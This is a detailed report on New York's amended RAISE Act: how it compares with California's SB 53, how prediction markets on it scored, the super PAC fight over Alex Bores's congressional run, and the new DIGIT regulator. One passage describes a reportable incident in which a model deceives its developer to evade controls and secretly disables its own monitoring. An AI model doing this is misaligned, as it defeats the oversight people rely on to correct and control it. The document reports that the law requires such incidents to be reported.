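Three of the amended law's duties apply to all frontier developers, whatever their revenue. They must publish a basic transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, report critical safety incidents, and make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must pay fees and produce a framework, a disclosure statement and summaries of their risk assessments.

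The penalties apply only to large developers. The attorney general may sue where "a large frontier developer" fails to publish a document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Davis Wright Tremaine lists the fines under provisions for all frontier developers, which could mislead a small one. Davis Polk more accurately observes that the law provides no enforcement against smaller developers for false statements about risk. The law doesn't provide any for their other duties either. Smaller developers would still have to obey other laws, such as those against fraud.

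SB 53 limits its fines in the same way. But its ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, and employees can sue to enforce it, so a small developer in California has at least one enforceable duty under the act.

#### The laboratory without revenue

The laboratory from the June example, which spends $150 million training a model and offers it free, had the same obligations as Google under the June bill. Under the amended law, it is a frontier developer but not a large one.

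When the developer releases the model, it must publish its web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. The developer does not have to test whether the model helps people make weapons. If it tests and finds that the model does, it does not have to publish the result or hold the model back. It may not mislead the public about the danger, but it faces no fine under the law if it does.

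A laboratory would probably enter the upper tier at once if a large technology company took control of it, because the revenue of affiliates counts. If the laboratory's own revenue passed $500 million, the additional duties would begin the following January.

In the variation where the final run cost $90 million, the laboratory had no duties under the June bill. The amended law has no cost threshold, so the same laboratory is now a frontier developer. As computing becomes cheaper, more companies will cross the compute threshold. Those without much revenue will have only the three basic duties.

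Outsiders can often check a revenue test, and it spares companies that might struggle with the paperwork. But a laboratory that can spend $150 million on a training run can afford to write a safety plan, and having no customers does not make its model less dangerous if thieves or terrorists get hold of it. The amended law is close to voluntary for the kind of developer that the June bill's spending test was best suited to catch.

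#### The theft of weights

In the other June example, thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt. The June bill required a report if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under the amended law, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Neither the amended law nor SB 53 would therefore require the developer to report this theft to the state, even if the developer's own tests show that the stolen model can help someone build a biological weapon.

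If someone later uses the stolen model to injure a person, the 72 hours start when the developer has reason to believe that the theft led to the injury. By then the thieves may have had the model for months, in which case the short deadline does little good.

A large developer could still face a fine if the thieves succeeded because it had neglected the security practices in its framework. The attorney general would first have to find out about the theft, perhaps from the press or an employee. The regulator could try to issue a rule requiring companies to report such thefts, since it may add reporting requirements that promote safety. A developer might object that the legislature had deliberately limited the definition to thefts that cause injury.

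In one situation, the law does require a report before anyone is hurt. The model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore have to report within 72 hours that a model had secretly disabled its own monitoring, but would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had stolen the same model if no one had been hurt.

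### How close the two laws are

Morrison Foerster told clients that the amendment aligned New York's law "more closely" with California's and might make it easier to comply in several states. Pozza and colleagues agreed that it brought some key definitions into line, but called other provisions "a marked departure" from SB 53 and the result "another unique state standard". The two firms disagree less than these phrases suggest, because Morrison Foerster was describing how much New York had changed its law since the June bill, while Pozza and colleagues were describing the remaining differences from California's. Both mention the 72-hour deadline as a difference between the two laws.

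Pozza and colleagues also wrote that New York's law was in tension with the Trump administration's wish to replace a patchwork of state laws with national legislation. Anyone who wants a single national rule will see even small differences between state laws as a problem.

The extra work for a company that already complies with SB 53 is a better measure of how close the two laws are. Davis Polk advised such companies to reuse their California procedures. They would also need to report incidents faster, file a registration, pay the fee, send their internal-use summaries to a second recipient and perhaps write a more detailed framework. They would not have to run different safety tests or hold back any model they could release in California. *Regulating the Frontier*, a 2026 report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the two laws with a later one from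 Illinois and finds that all three are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

On that measure, Morrison Foerster gave the better summary of the law Hochul signed in March. "Marked departure" is a fair description of the reporting deadline and the regulator, but too strong for the law as a whole. The phrase could become accurate if the regulator used its rulemaking power ambitiously, which no California agency can do under SB 53.

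The two laws are similar enough to share some legal risks. Davis Wright Tremaine thought both could be prime targets for a federal challenge. A ruling that federal law overrides California's framework and reporting requirements would also threaten most of New York's, though challengers might need a separate argument against New York's registration duty and fees.

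## Scoring the forecasts against the outcome

Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but the largest prediction market on the bill took three more weeks to settle whether it had become law. She had signed the text on the understanding that the legislature would replace it with another. Whether a forecast that "the bill" would become law was right therefore depends on how much the text could change and still count as the same bill.

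Eric Neyman, an AI safety researcher, created and judged the market on Manifold. His rules counted a weakened bill as enacted unless it became "a fundamentally different bill", as a Texas AI bill called TRAIGA had. He apologised to traders for the vague wording and wrote that he suspected the vagueness would never matter.

### The ruling of 11 December and the resolution

When news broke on 11 December that Hochul wanted to replace the bill with SB 53 almost word for word, Neyman told traders that the market would resolve "NO" if she succeeded. Manifold's automatic summary of his comment gave the answer as "Not approved by the legislature", although the legislature had approved the bill in June. Traders evidently ignored the summary. A copy of the page saved between Neyman's ruling and the signing shows that answer at 0.9%, "approved by the legislature but has not become law" at 57%, and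 enactment at 43%, down from 80% on 8 December.

The ruling may not explain the whole fall. The smaller Manifold market, which was only about whether Hochul would sign by 31 December, also fell, from 80% to 49%, though its rules had not changed. Taken at face value, those prices suggest that most of the drop came from fear of a veto, which was reasonable while the talks were deadlocked. But the smaller market's traders may simply have followed the larger one, since Neyman and probably others were active in both.

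After the signing, one trader quoted Axios' report that the sponsors had won stronger reporting rules and concluded that this was "not a near-verbatim replacement". Neyman was less sure, because he thought the final deal did not overlap much with the original bill. He asked for arguments, preferably from traders without large positions, and put off the decision until the text appeared in January.

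He had a large position himself. A tag on his 11 December comment shows that he had sold 9,710 mana of shares in enactment, and by the signing he was betting against it. He then sold that position for 18,235 mana and promised not to trade in the market again, so that he would have no incentive to resolve it either way. He had also publicly urged people to donate to Bores's campaign for Congress, which might have inclined him to see the act as a success.

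On 5 January he proposed letting two AI models, Claude 4.5 Opus and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, decide how the market should resolve. He would give them the bill as it stood when the market opened, the final version and his resolution criteria. If they disagreed, he would poll his colleagues on Slack. The rewrite appeared in the Assembly the next day. Both models answered "Has become law", and Manifold resolved the market that way on 9 January. The last price shown beside the result was 90%, so traders still saw some risk of the opposite ruling. The smaller market, which didn't require comparing the texts, had resolved yes on 4 January.

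The two models' agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both used the same criteria, which heavily favoured yes. The comparison itself was hard, though. The market's description mentions whistleblower protections, so the original text was probably a version from before 9 June, which was even further from the final law than the bill the legislature passed.

### When an amended bill is still the same bill

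A judge who considered only legal form could easily have resolved the market on 1 January 2026, the date in its title. Hochul had not yet signed the chapter amendment, so the RAISE Act was law with the June bill's text unchanged. An update to the market on 20 December wrongly stated that the version on the Senate's website was not the text Hochul had signed.

Neyman's exception could never have applied under a test based only on the signed text. In Texas, the sponsor replaced the bill before the legislature voted on it. In New York, the governor's changes come after the vote, so this test would count a bill she has agreed to gut as a complete success.

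Comparing the wording gives nearly the opposite answer, because the amended law keeps the June article's number and name but takes most of its language from California's SB 53. But legislators can repeal and replace a statute while keeping its substance, so new wording alone is weak evidence that the substance changed.

On 6 December, Neyman clarified that a "NO" would require a complete change in the bill's function, "as if it was a totally different bill". By this third test, the answer was clearly yes. Both the June bill and the amended law make the largest developers publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, and both let the attorney general seek fines if they don't.

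But a verbatim copy of SB 53 would have passed the same test, since SB 53 does those things too. The ruling of 11 December therefore fits badly with the clarification five days earlier. The ruling is defensible because saying that the New York legislature's bill had become law would be misleading if nothing the legislature wrote had survived. That principle is sensible, but traders who had bought at 80% could not have known it would apply.

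The final resolution was correct under the published rules. Outside the market, Neyman wrote in December that Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, "Admittedly, in a weakened form". His rules counted almost exactly this case as enactment. *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, which he published in April 2026, also says that the act became law in December and notes in a footnote that the final version is different.

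Disputes of this kind are a familiar problem. In *Mantic Monday*, the blogger Scott Alexander discusses a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be "prevented from fulfilling his duties", and wonders whether getting stuck in a lift and missing a meeting would count. Because thousands of markets resolve every month, he expects at least one to depend on such an edge case. The rules of the RAISE Act market treated heavy amendment as an edge case too, although it was one of the most likely outcomes for a contentious bill on Hochul's desk.

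### Brier scores under both rulings

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If an event has a chance *q* of happening, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters therefore do best, on average, by stating the probability they actually believe.

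The table gives scores for five prices from Neyman's market. Mowshowitz recorded the June price, and the 8 December price comes from *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act*, an appeal to New York residents to defend the stricter provisions.

| Date (2025) | Chance of enactment | Score as resolved (yes) | Score if resolved no |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 57% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Early August | 63% | 0.14 | 0.40 |
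| Early December | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 8 December | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Mid-December | 43% | 0.32 | 0.18 |

These scores depend as much on a judgement about the word "fundamentally" as on what happened in Albany. The opposite ruling would have reversed the ranking. The price of 80% would have gone from the best forecast to the worst, with a score 16 times as high, even though Hochul would have signed the same bill on the same day and struck the same deal.

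Even perfect knowledge of the negotiations would not have improved a trader's expected score much. Suppose a trader had known on 11 December what Hochul would sign and what the rewrite would contain, but thought there was a 70% chance that Neyman would count it. The best forecast would have been 70%, with an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, barely better than the 0.25 guaranteed by answering 50%.

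The mid-December price is especially hard to interpret, because it combined the chance that Hochul would sign with the chance that the result would count. A trader who expected a deal that might gut the bill could have put those chances at 80% and 54%. Another, who thought a veto slightly more likely than not, could have put them at 49% and 88%. Both pairs multiply to 43%, so both traders would have scored 0.32 in Neyman's market. In the smaller market, which covered only the signature, they would have scored 0.04 and 0.26.

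Good Judgment Open had worded its question more carefully, so that it would close once Hochul signed or vetoed the bill, whatever the legislature did later. The crowd's forecast of 58.8% scores 0.17, and its forecast of 31% the day before scores 0.47.

These results are weak evidence of who forecasts well. On a single yes-or-no question, the highest probability scores best if the answer is yes. If the true chance of enactment was 60%, a forecast of 80% would still beat a forecast of 60% six times out of ten. The later forecasts could also draw on later news, although in mid-December the news made the price less accurate.

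The prices were also a poor measure of informed opinion. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* found no relevant market on Kalshi, Polymarket or PredictIt, where people bet real money. Neyman's market ended with 37 traders and about 140,000 mana of trading, more than half of it after the mid-December copy. The smaller market's 60% in late October was based on a total of 349 mana, about a third of what Manifold gives a new user.

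Traders did not seem to distinguish much between questions either. In August, Manifold's *Will there be a NY State AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 63%, the same as Neyman's market. Its price should have been higher, because it would resolve yes if Hochul signed any bill on AI safety or regulation that year, a condition that many more laws would have met. Read literally, the rules on AI companions that she had approved earlier in the year might already have met it.

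### The AI model's estimate of amendments

In June, OpenAI's o3-pro had given the bill a 65% chance of becoming law as passed and a 15% chance of becoming law with amendments, which left 20% for no law at all. With three possible outcomes, the Brier score adds up the squared error on each and runs from 0 to 2. The bill became law with amendments, so the model's score is

0.65² + (1 − 0.15)² + 0.20² = 0.4225 + 0.7225 + 0.04 = 1.185,

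or about 1.19. Someone who knew nothing and gave each outcome a third would have scored 0.67. Yet if one asks only whether the bill became law, the same forecast amounts to 80% for yes and scores 0.08 on this scale. The model was right about the signature and badly wrong about what would come with it.

The 15% chance o3-pro gave to amendments was close to Hochul's average of one bill in seven. A forecast based only on her average rates (14% for amendment, 16% for a veto and 70% for a signature without changes) would have scored 1.26, slightly worse than o3-pro.

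A better starting point would have been the amendment rate for contentious bills signed in December, but nobody seems to have calculated it. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* counted 268 bills from December 2024 and found no database linking them to their chapter amendments. Its author estimated that the work would take about a week and declined to give a probability of significant amendment. Even a rough guess of 50% for amendment, 30% for a signature without changes and 20% for no law would have done well, scoring 0.38.

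The insiders who had expected a signed but weakened bill came closer than o3-pro, but they gave no numbers to score.

### A question about what would survive

The three-way forecast still did not measure how strict the law would be, because correcting a section number would have counted as an amendment, just as removing the deployment ban would.

Forecasters could instead have asked which provisions would survive. *Consider calling the NY governor about the RAISE Act* had a suitable list, of seven points on which its author thought the June bill better for safety than SB 53:

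- the deployment ban;
- coverage based on the cost of computing;
- the clause on distilled models;
- the rule that a company buying full rights to a model takes over the developer's duties;
- the 72-hour reporting deadline;
- fines of up to $30 million;
- the broader definition of a safety incident.

The question for each of the seven provisions could have been whether it would be in the law as it stood on 1 July 2026, with all bets cancelled if Hochul vetoed the bill. Only the 72-hour deadline survived intact. Someone who had taken the market's 80% as the chance that each provision would survive would have had an average Brier score of 0.55 (lower is better), compared with 0.15 for someone who gave each a 30% chance.

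Seven answers from one negotiation are not independent tests, because a governor who starts from California's text is likely to drop several provisions at once. Splitting a few dozen traders among seven questions would also have made each price less reliable. Some provisions can survive in part, so questions about them would have needed thresholds. The maximum fine, for example, ended at $3 million, three times California's but a tenth of the June bill's.

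## November 2025 to June 2026: the super PAC campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores was running for Congress while Hochul was deciding what to do with his bill. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a super PAC that AI investors and executives had set up three months earlier, named him its first target. It spent about $8 million against him before the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. Supporters of AI regulation, several of them linked to Anthropic, spent more than twice as much to help him, but he finished second.

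### Leading the Future and its choice of target

As a super PAC, Leading the Future may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Most of its money came from a few people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also contributed.

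The group had less money than its publicity suggested. In April 2026 it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports. Two months later, federal filings showed about $75 million, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Affiliates that file elsewhere may account for some of the difference, and some was probably money that donors had only promised. The group had said that the Brockmans would give a second $25 million in early 2026, but they never did, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

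Two political consultants ran the group, Josh Vlasto on the Democratic side and Zac Moffatt on the Republican. According to Common Dreams, Vlasto had been chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, Hochul's predecessor as governor. The group had a separate arm for each party, and the Democratic one, Think Big, paid for the advertisements against Bores.

Their model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, then using it to punish candidates who favour unwelcome regulation and reward those who don't. The size of the fund matters as much as the spending, because a politician who expects an attack may avoid provoking one.

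Bores was an obvious first target. On 17 November, the group's leaders said he had pushed "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" America's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Transformer reported that they also called the RAISE Act a clear example of uninformed, bureaucratic state laws that would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership. The group said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead.

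The choice made less sense as a way of changing votes in Congress. New York's 12th district covers the middle of Manhattan, where Democrats outnumber Republicans seven to one, so the winner of the primary was almost certain to take the seat. About a dozen candidates wanted to succeed the retiring Jerry Nadler. Bores's main rival was Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. In an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2026), Morten Bay, a research fellow at the University of Southern California, said the district was an odd one for Trump-friendly donors to invest in.

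The choice makes more sense if the group was trying to influence other legislators. Adam Kovacevich, whose trade group, the Chamber of Progress, had lobbied against the bill, described the message to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, as a warning that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry's input will become a target. On that account, who won the seat mattered little as long as Bores lost.

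### The advertisements

In the first advertisement, Think Big accused the RAISE Act of "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". It spent nearly $120,000 on the ad in December, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). The ad came out in the same week as Hochul's rewrite of the act, which would have removed most of that patchwork.

The second, in January, was about immigration. Bores had worked as an engineer at Palantir, which had a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Think Big spent $326,000 on a television and digital advertisement that accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars by building and selling technology for ICE. According to Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*, the advertisement showed his LinkedIn page, and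 a narrator said that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech".

Bores's campaign sent the group a cease-and-desist letter calling the advertisement false and defamatory, and sent similar letters to television stations. Bores said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had refused to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract he did work on. His campaign said a database system he helped patent in 2018 was used to read the loan records of large banks. He also said he left Palantir because of its work for ICE, although City & State pointed out that the controversy began well before he left.

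The advertisement relied on the fact that Bores worked at Palantir while the company had a contract with ICE. That shows he was paid by a company that served ICE, but not that he built anything for the agency. In his reply to the letter, Vlasto gave no evidence of such work. He demanded that Bores disclose which products he had worked on and whether ICE had used them, which suggests that the group didn't know when it ran the advertisement.

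The attack was awkward because Lonsdale, a Trump supporter and a donor to the network, had co-founded the company that the advertisement condemned. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale's money had gone to the network's Republican arm, not to Think Big. That may be true, but Think Big belonged to the same network, and Vlasto worked for both.

The super PAC opposed Bores over an AI law but ran advertisements about deportation, probably because very few voters would have turned against him for regulating AI. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. ICE was deeply unpopular in Manhattan, and most of the candidates in the primary wanted to abolish it.

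By June the group was also attacking Bores as Anthropic's candidate. Vlasto said that Anthropic, its investors and groups it funded were spending millions to send him to Congress. Several rivals repeated the charge. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told Bores in a debate that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic".

Leading the Future kept attacking Bores after its original reason for doing so had weakened. According to the Associated Press, the group accepted the modified RAISE Act that came out of the December negotiation but still described Bores's views as extreme. Its December advertisement accounted for about 1.5% of what it eventually spent against him, so it spent nearly all the money after Hochul had signed the bill, when the spending could no longer affect the terms of the deal.

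### The claim that the campaign frightened Hochul

One of the people who had read Hochul's rewrite told Transformer, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her". Transformer noted that the first advertisement came early, more than six months before the primary. Hochul had to act on the bill within days of the advertisement, so the group may have aimed it at her as well as at voters.

The timing suggests what Leading the Future wanted, but it is much weaker evidence about what Hochul did. She proposed her rewrite that same week, so the advertisement had little or no time to influence her. If anything about the group frightened her, it was more likely the November announcement and the size of its fund. The source opposed her proposal and did not claim to know her thinking.

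Some of the opposing evidence is also weaker than it looks. Hochul's spokesperson denied only that donations played a role, but the suspicion was that Hochul feared money spent against her. A governor's office would deny that in any case.

Bores's fundraiser for her raised $250,000, twice the cost of the December advertisement, but that would not have protected her in her 2026 re-election campaign from Leading the Future, which had tens of millions of dollars to spend. She would have had some reason to fear its opposition, since it later funded a committee supporting a Republican candidate for governor of Florida.

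Hochul's earlier remarks are stronger evidence. She had complained about differing state rules two months before the group named Bores, so she had a reason to copy California's law whether or not anyone threatened her.

She also signed the bill. A group that opposed state AI laws would have preferred a veto to any signed version, so she was at least not frightened enough to veto it. The signature alone does not rule out some influence, because her first text would have put little burden on the industry. But she made concessions to the sponsors in the ten days or so after the advertisement appeared, which is harder to explain if she feared the group.

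The super PAC probably had little effect on the law. It may have made Hochul somewhat more confident that a copy of SB 53 was the safe choice, but her choice can be explained without it. Any influence the industry had more likely came from ordinary lobbying, which had been going on since June.

### The money for Bores

The largest group on Bores's side was Public First, a network that supporters of AI regulation created to oppose Leading the Future. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, led it. Anthropic announced in February that it was giving $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

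Anthropic clearly strengthened the network supporting Bores, but rivals who called him a pawn of the company were exaggerating, because he had other sources of support. Carson said his organisation had raised $30 million from non-governmental organisations before Anthropic contributed. Sledge also reports that Anthropic gave money to the nonprofit on condition that it not be spent on elections. That condition has limited effect, because a gift that covers a nonprofit's other costs frees money for campaigning.

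Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged about $3.5 million more. The Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC that had raised $5 million, started advertising for Bores five days before the primary (Wimbish 2026, *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*).

Staff at the AI companies also gave directly to Bores's campaign. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed 56 contributions from Anthropic employees, totalling $186,000, and 21 from OpenAI employees, totalling $57,500. OpenAI's president was funding the attacks on Bores at the time.

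#### Why the totals differ

Published figures range from about $4 million to more than $8 million for spending against Bores, and from about $4 million to $19 million for spending in his favour. In the last weeks of a campaign, super PACs must report such spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) within a day or two, and each report includes a running total. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) listed $6,471,052 spent against Bores by 9 June. The *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) from Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm, listed $3,904,459 spent in his favour by the same date.

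NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* and West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026) add later figures.

| Source | Date (2026) | Against Bores | For Bores | Counted on his side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million | three super PACs |
| FEC reports | 9 June | $6.5 million | $3.9 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC only |
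| Newsday | before the primary | $7.6 million | over $10 million | groups partly funded by Anthropic |
| West Side Spirit | 24 June | $8 million | $11 million | Public First Action |
| NOTUS | after the primary | $8 million | $13 million | Public First network |
| Rogelberg | 26 June | $8 million | $19 million | all super PACs favouring AI safety |
| Stan | 5 November | over $8.1 million | $15 million | Public First |

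The figures for spending against Bores differ only because they come from different dates. In his statement after the primary, Bores used a figure of $10 million, which is higher than the recorded spending but matches what he said the donors had pledged at the start.

The figures for spending in his favour also depend on which groups are counted. Sledge, working from FEC records, found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million for or against him. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.1 million leaves $13.2 million for Public First, which matches NOTUS's figure. The remaining $6 million or so of the $19 million total would then have come from other groups, such as the Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back, which had spent $1.9 million by early June.

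Even the official records may overstate the total. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*, which lists individual payments from federal filings, shows six payments of exactly $294,142 by Jobs and Democracy PAC between 15 and 17 June, and five of exactly $114,285 on 16 June. The committee may have bought the same package of advertisements several times, or it may have reported one purchase more than once. If all the repeated amounts in that week were duplicates, the list's total would be about $2.5 million too high, and Public First's actual spending would be closer to $11 million.

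By any of these counts, most of Public First's money seems to have arrived in the last two weeks. Think Big had been attacking Bores since December, so voters had heard the case against him for months before his wealthiest supporters spent most of their money.

### The result

Lasher won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 34% in the unofficial election-night count, West Side Spirit reported, and Schlossberg came a distant third. The Associated Press called the race shortly after 10pm, and Bores conceded within minutes.

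Lasher had strong support of his own. Nadler, his former boss, wanted Lasher to succeed him. Hochul also endorsed Lasher and came to his victory party. He had been her director of policy when she first became governor. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York City, gave $10 million to Stand For New York, a super PAC that promoted Lasher.

Bloomberg therefore spent more to elect Lasher than Leading the Future spent to defeat Bores. Together they spent about $18 million, compared with about $19 million spent in support of Bores. These sums make up most of the outside money in the race, which topped $40 million according to *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026) and made it the most expensive House primary of the election cycle.

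In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. The phrase was unfair to the companies in a narrow sense, because the spending came from political groups and individual donors. OpenAI had publicly said that no outside political group spoke for it.

### Deterrence or backfire

Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI, and wrote in June that his race would show every other politician what to expect, according to The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project (2025) predicted on the day Leading the Future named him that the attacks would help him by strengthening his reputation as a champion of AI safety. Bores joked to *WIRED* that month about thanking Leading the Future for its "partnership" in drawing attention to the issue. Both predictions can be right, since an attack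 may raise a candidate's profile and still make others unwilling to face the same.

#### Whether the attacks helped him

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had backed the RAISE Act, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before the super PAC stepped in. He thought the backlash had lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. Calvin also noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat, which he took as a sign that the group knew it was not responsible. Asked for comment, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

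A rise from single digits to 34% is large, but little-known candidates in an open race often start low and gain as voters make up their minds. Bores also had a record in the Assembly, his own campaign and $19 million of outside help. Moore (2026) reported in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* that it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt his chances of winning, and it remains unclear after the result.

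The evidence that the campaign backfired financially is much stronger. Public First existed to counter Leading the Future, and Larsen said his decision to get involved "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates. Supporters spent more than twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future spent against him. Without the attacks, people worried about AI would probably still have spent some money supporting him, but hardly $19 million. The money also let his rivals argue that he was one company's candidate, so it may have won him fewer votes than that much spending normally would.

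Leading the Future's contribution to Bores's defeat is just as uncertain. NOTUS called the result one of the group's first victories in a competitive election. The five-point gap was small enough that $8 million of attacks could have made the difference. But Rogelberg notes that observers expected Lasher to win anyway, and his endorsements and Bloomberg's money are enough to explain the result without the super PAC.

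#### What voters were deciding

The primary was a poor test of support for AI regulation, because the two leading candidates largely agreed about it. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Carson said before the vote that Lasher was very good on AI too, adding "We win either way". Leading the Future spent $8 million helping Lasher defeat Bores, but if it wanted a Congress less inclined to regulate AI, the result probably gained it little.

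National polls suggest that AI had limited power to decide the race for or against Bores. In a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. A survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Voters who think so can still choose a member of Congress for other reasons, but the polls make it hard to argue that Manhattan's Democrats rejected Bores for regulating AI.

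#### Whether other legislators took fright

After the primary, an opinion piece in Common Dreams cited Bores's loss as evidence that the super PAC's approach "may be working". His loss is weak evidence of deterrence, which depends on what other politicians do next. Part of any deterrent effect would also be invisible, because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to introduce.

Lasher's victory shows that a politician could support the RAISE Act and win. But Leading the Future attacked the bill's author and left Lasher, its co-sponsor, alone, so a cautious legislator might conclude that they could safely vote for AI regulation but would risk being attacked if they led it.

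The other early signs suggested that the campaign had not deterred politicians from taking up AI regulation. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, won his contest for a Utah state Senate seat on the same day as the New York primary. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he had criticised AI super PACs throughout his campaign. By September, Bores told Gioino, seven major presidential candidates had contacted him since the primary, as had 16 members of Congress in the previous week alone. This is Bores's own account, and all of them were Democrats, but politicians who had become afraid of the subject would have had little reason to contact him.

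Deterrence also requires the group to be able to repeat the threat. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that it was hard to see another battle like this one coming. The two networks had put 42% of their primary spending into this one race, and neither could afford to spend that much on every state legislator who sponsored an AI bill.

### After the primary

Bores launched a nonprofit called Who Decides on 15 September with Anna Myers, his former chief of staff. It had raised $10 million and aimed to raise another $20 million in 2027. It plans to help organisations already trusted by Democrats develop their own positions on AI, focusing on 11 battleground states before the 2028 elections. Bores said he was not trying to outspend Leading the Future. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that he told The Intercept the money spent on his race had "really served to elevate the issue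 of AI".

Leading the Future lost some support within the industry. In June Brockman wrote to OpenAI staff that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become and did not plan to give it more money. In July some OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

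Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that the group still had $31 million in July and predicted that its biggest spending was yet to come. Instead, the group became more cautious, spending about $10 million on the November general election, mostly in safe seats, and finishing with just over $20 million unspent. Its committees' largest effort in a competitive race, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, also failed.

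Sledge suggests that the New York primary may have led the industry to keep a lower profile. It was probably one cause among several, because public anger over data centres and jobs was growing at the same time, and in November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But the group had set out to show that regulating AI could end a career, and after June it mostly avoided contests where it might have to show that again.

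Andrew Gounardes, who had carried the RAISE Act through the state Senate, is not among Leading the Future's reported targets. Federal records would not show spending in a state Senate race, so the group may still have spent against him. If it did not, the most likely reason is that he was not running for Congress. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* describes the group's plan as an effort to elect friendlier federal lawmakers, and a national rule that overrides state laws would nullify the RAISE Act even if Gounardes kept his seat.

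## April to December 2026: New York prepares to enforce the law and considers going further

When Hochul signed the amended law in March 2026, a company that already followed SB 53 had to do little more to comply in New York. By autumn she was talking about new safeguards, Gounardes had introduced a bill that would restore much of what he had given up in 2025, and California politicians wanted to go beyond SB 53. The close match between the two laws probably won't last, though both states may tighten their rules in the same direction.

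### The new regulator

The amended law placed its regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the Department of Financial Services. Hochul had announced DIGIT in her 2026 State of the State programme with a broader purpose than the RAISE Act. The Business Council of New York State's *2026 State of the State Summary* (2026) describes it as a central authority for digital safety that would devise new approaches and enforce rules consistently.

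On 21 September Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director in charge of the RAISE Act's rollout. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and used to run compliance at Theta Lake, a Californian AI security company, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

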